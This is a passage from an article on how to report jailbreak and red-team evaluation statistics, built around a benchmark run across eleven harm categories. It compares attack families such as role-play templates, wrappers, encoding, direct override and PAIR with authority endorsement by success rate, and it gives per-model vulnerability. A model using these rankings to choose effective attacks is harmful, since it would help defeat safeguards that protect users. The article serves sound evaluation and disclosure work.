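The chart below shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the rate of harmful answers in each category of the MLCommons run. The letter O marks each estimate (capital where the standard error is below 3 points, lowercase otherwise), and dashes cover the 95% interval. Vertical bars mark zero, colons mark the average rise of 7.57 points, and a plus sign shows where an interval crosses either of them.

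```
Child sexual exploitation              |   ----+-O-----
Defamation                             | ------o-------
Hate                                ---+---o---+---
Intellectual property                  | ------+o-------
Indiscriminate weapons                 |       :-----O-----
Non-violent crimes                     |    ---+---o------
Privacy                            ----+--o----+--
Sex-related crimes                     |   ----+-O-----
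Suicide and self-harm             -----+-o-----+-
Sexual content               -------o--+-----  :
Violent crimes                         |       : -----O-----
All categories                         |     <==>
                            -10        0        10        20
```

| Harm category | Harmful answers to plain prompts | Baseline rate | Attack success rate | Rise (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
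| Child sexual exploitation | 10 of 192 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 4 to 15 |
| Defamation | 22 of 192 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 2 to 15 |
| Hate | 34 of 192 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | −3 to 11 |
| Intellectual property | 27 of 192 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 2 to 16 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 of 192 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 9 to 19 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 of 192 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 5 to 18 |
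| Privacy | 34 of 192 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | −4 to 10 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 of 192 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 4 to 15 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 of 192 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | −5 to 9 |
| Sexual content | 39 of 192 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | −10 to 5 |
| Violent crimes | 3 of 192 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 10 to 20 |
| All categories | 234 of 2,112 | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 | 6 to 9 |

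The rates and rises come from Maple and colleagues. The counts follow from the baseline rates, and each attack success rate is based on about 2,112 answers. Each interval is the rise plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard errors use the earlier clustering formula, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 between a prompt's plain and attacked rates. They include uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but not from the choice of models or the judge's errors.

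Four of the 11 intervals cross zero, which is about what one would expect if the attacks had the same effect in every category. With these standard errors, if the attacks had added exactly 7.57 points in each category, about four intervals would still cross zero on average. So one can't conclude from the count that the attacks worked on seven types of harm and failed on four.

The categories probably differ. Under the same assumptions, the heterogeneity test gives a Q of 29 on 10 degrees of freedom (p of about 0.001). The intervals for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons lie entirely above the average line, and the interval for sexual content lies entirely below it. The intervals for hate, privacy and self-harm cross both the average line and the zero line, so the data for these categories are compatible with an average effect or none. The estimate for hate is slightly closer to the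 average than to zero.

A row that misses the average line is worth a closer look, but with 11 rows there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one misses it by luck.

Results for individual prompts would improve this chart more than anything else, because they would replace the assumed correlations with measured ones. The interval for violent crimes runs from 13 to 17 points if all answers are independent and from 8 to 23 if the within-prompt correlation is 0.3. Prompt-level results would also show how consistently each prompt succeeds, which could differ between two harm categories with equal success rates. In its summary of its statistical guidance, NIST describes a similar difference between two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. Models tended to get the same questions right or wrong every time on one set, but were less consistent on each question in the other.

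### Three harmful answers out of 192

The baseline rate for violent crimes needs its own interval, and the usual textbook method, the Wald interval, works badly here. It is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of answers. For 3 of 192, the formula gives −0.2% to 3.3%. The lower limit is impossible, but the upper limit is a more serious problem because the formula estimates the error from the measured rate. When that rate is too low by chance, the interval is also too narrow. At a measured rate of 0% or 100%, the interval has no width.

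The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It includes every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of the measured one. With z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is 0.5% to 4.5% for 3 of 192, 0% to 2.0% for 0 of 192, and 98.0% to 100% for 192 of 192. The exact binomial method used earlier gives 0.3% to 4.5% for 3 of 192, so either method would work.

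If the true rate were 1.56% and a team repeated a test of 192 independent answers many times, the Wald interval would contain the true rate only about 80% of the time, compared with about 97% for the Wilson interval.

The 192 answers come from 24 prompts, however, so they are not independent. At a within-prompt correlation of 0.1, they carry as much information as about 113 independent answers, and the Wilson interval widens to 0.4% to 5.9%. A report should state the method and the n it used, since "95% interval" alone could refer to any of these intervals.

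Some categories have too few prompts for any interval to be much use. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that is a judgement loosely based on simulations. The 24 prompts in each MLCommons category would meet it, but the ten per category in JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench would not.

### Rules for the rest of the summary

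Every category the team tested should have a row, and the summary should name anything the team excluded and give the reason. The CONSORT checklist for trials (Hopewell and colleagues) likewise includes exclusions with reasons, and important changes made after the trial began. MLCommons reports its exclusions fairly well. It says it left its twelfth harm category, specialised advice, outside the benchmark's scope. It also says it ran a twelfth attack, of a type called content framing and deception, but dropped the results because of a limitation in the judge.

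A summary can also show how much an exclusion could have changed the result. If the twelfth attack had supplied a twelfth of the attacked answers, the overall attack success rate would have been between 17.1% (if it always failed) and 25.4% (if it always succeeded), compared with 18.65% without it.

The team should choose the order of the rows before seeing the results. Sorting by size puts violent crimes at the top of the MLCommons table and makes first place look more certain than it is. The chart above keeps the published table's order, which doesn't depend on the results.

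Each row or comparison also needs a label showing whether the team planned it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which tests how search and other conditions change AI answers, lists its primary tests and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to them. It labels the remaining analyses exploratory and gives their p-values uncorrected. A red team could do the same with one extra column, plus a link to the dated plan so readers can check that the labels came before the results. In the MLCommons chart, the intervals and the heterogeneity test would be labeled exploratory because they were calculated here from published results.

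Models and attacks should have separate panels. A harm category, a model and an attack are three ways of dividing the same answers, so a single list would count each success three times and invite meaningless comparisons. Each panel also needs its own test for differences. An attack panel for the MLCommons run would look like this:

| Type of attack | Attack success rate | Rise above baseline (points) |
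|---|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% | 24.6 |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% | 21.7 |
| Encoding, direct override and two types of perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% | 0.9 to 3.8 |
| Content framing and deception | Excluded (judge limitation) | – |

The last column uses the overall baseline of 11.08%, which is how often models answered plain requests. The attacks in the third row succeeded slightly more often, at 12% to 15%. Maple and colleagues add that encoding may fail because a model can't decode the request, in which case a more capable model might be more vulnerable.

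The model panel would show an average rise of about 21 points for the three smaller models, a rise of 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, and a drop for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. A reader who saw only the category panel could easily assume the attacks worked on all eight models.

If an attack has several settings, it needs a panel too. For PAIR on Mistral 7B, the experiment by Maple and colleagues on attack settings fits into nine cells:

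| PAIR template | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The table shows that more rounds helped every template, that authority endorsement always did best, and that a headline figure of 69% would be the highest of nine rates.

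### Rewriting an abstract

Many people read only the abstract. Hopewell and colleagues cite studies of medical journals in which abstracts made claims that were inconsistent with the full article or missing from it. Suppose someone summarised the MLCommons run like this:

> Jailbreaks make models ten times as likely to assist violent crime but have no significant effect on hate, privacy, self-harm or sexual content.

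The figures behind both halves of this imagined sentence are correct. The rate for violent crimes rose by a factor of 10.7, and the intervals for the other four categories cross zero. But the factor of ten depends on a baseline of three answers, and the second half counts line crossings. The sentence also suggests that hate is the safer category, although under attack the models gave harmful answers to 21.8% of hate prompts and 16.7% of violent crime prompts. An accurate version would be:

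> Eleven published attacks on eight open models raised the share of answers judged harmful from 11.1% to 18.7%, a rise of 7.6 points (95% interval 6 to 9). The measured change ranged from a rise of 15 points for violent crimes (1.6% to 16.7%) to a fall of 3 points for sexual content (20.3% to 17.7%). The average rise was about 21 points on three smaller models and about zero on five larger ones. In validation, the automated judge wrongly flagged 38% of safe answers as harmful.

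This is much longer but still fits in an abstract. It gives the range across categories without claiming that violent crimes rank first, which the data can't establish. The main text would have to explain how the interval allows for clustering.

### What current guidance asks for

The most relevant official guidance is NIST's draft AI 800-2. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until March 31. The draft is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark tested.

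The closest advice on subgroups is to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Item-level results would let readers build every table in this section. But the word "consider" makes this optional, and the evaluator may have a reason to prefer the aggregate. The Princeton researchers want reports to include the variation between runs on each task, the worst outcomes and the range of severity. They point out that a system that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably.

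NIST's other 2026 documents address different problems. In its statistical guidance, AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to choose an interval that matches the kind of accuracy they are measuring. The MLCommons intervals above describe similar prompts in general, not only the 24 in each category. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft on designing assessments around an organisation's own goals.

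*Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It builds on AI 800-2 but excludes red-team testing, even automated tests of refusal, and the interpretation of results. A red team would still benefit from its advice to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to record each change to the test, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

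Official guidance can also ask for an interval without saying how to calculate it, an omission that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* criticizes. A team following such guidance could calculate a Wald interval for 3 of 192 and publish a lower limit below zero.

Current practice falls well short of even general advice. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These results cover AI evaluation in general, so the rates for red teaming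 could be better or worse.

Reuel and colleagues propose a format that traces each score from a family of benchmarks down to a particular subset and scoring rule. This would connect an overall attack success rate to the category rates behind it. They let evaluators leave fields blank, because earlier forms and checklists demanded too much work and few people adopted them. Optional fields are a sensible way to encourage adoption, but they would let a developer omit its worst harm category. There is some evidence from medicine for stricter requirements. Hopewell and colleagues report that trials tend to be better reported in journals that endorse the CONSORT reporting guidelines. This is only an association, and journals can refuse to publish a paper, while nobody has that power over a company's system card.

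### Length, cost and hazardous detail

The full MLCommons grid has 968 rates, too many to read in a summary. The three panels need only about 30 rows, and the full grid can go in a data file. Reuel and colleagues similarly use separate views of the same record for researchers and policy readers.

Most of the extra figures take almost no extra work to produce. As Maple and colleagues point out in their paper on attack settings, a team that reports its best setting must already have run the others. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* calculates intervals and corrected comparisons from a spreadsheet. Better data costs money, especially human labels for checking the judge and extra prompts for small categories. A team that can't afford them can still report the wide intervals from its existing data.

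Hazardous detail is a more serious concern because a report could show attackers which method to try. MLCommons treats every disclosure as irreversible and weighs it against the worst realistic harm. It withholds its prompts, templates, code and the names of the attacks. It also withholds the judge's configuration, since developers could use it to train a model to satisfy the judge. But it publishes the judge's error rates and a rate for every harm category, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify reporting only an average.

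Prompt-level results can also be safe to publish if code numbers replace the prompts. A statistician can calculate intervals from a line such as "hate prompt 17: harmful in 2 of 8 plain answers and 30 of 88 attacked answers", but an attacker learns very little from it. Publishing the success rate of a named attack on weapons requests is riskier. A team that decides against it can mark the figure "withheld" in its row and give the number to an outside auditor.
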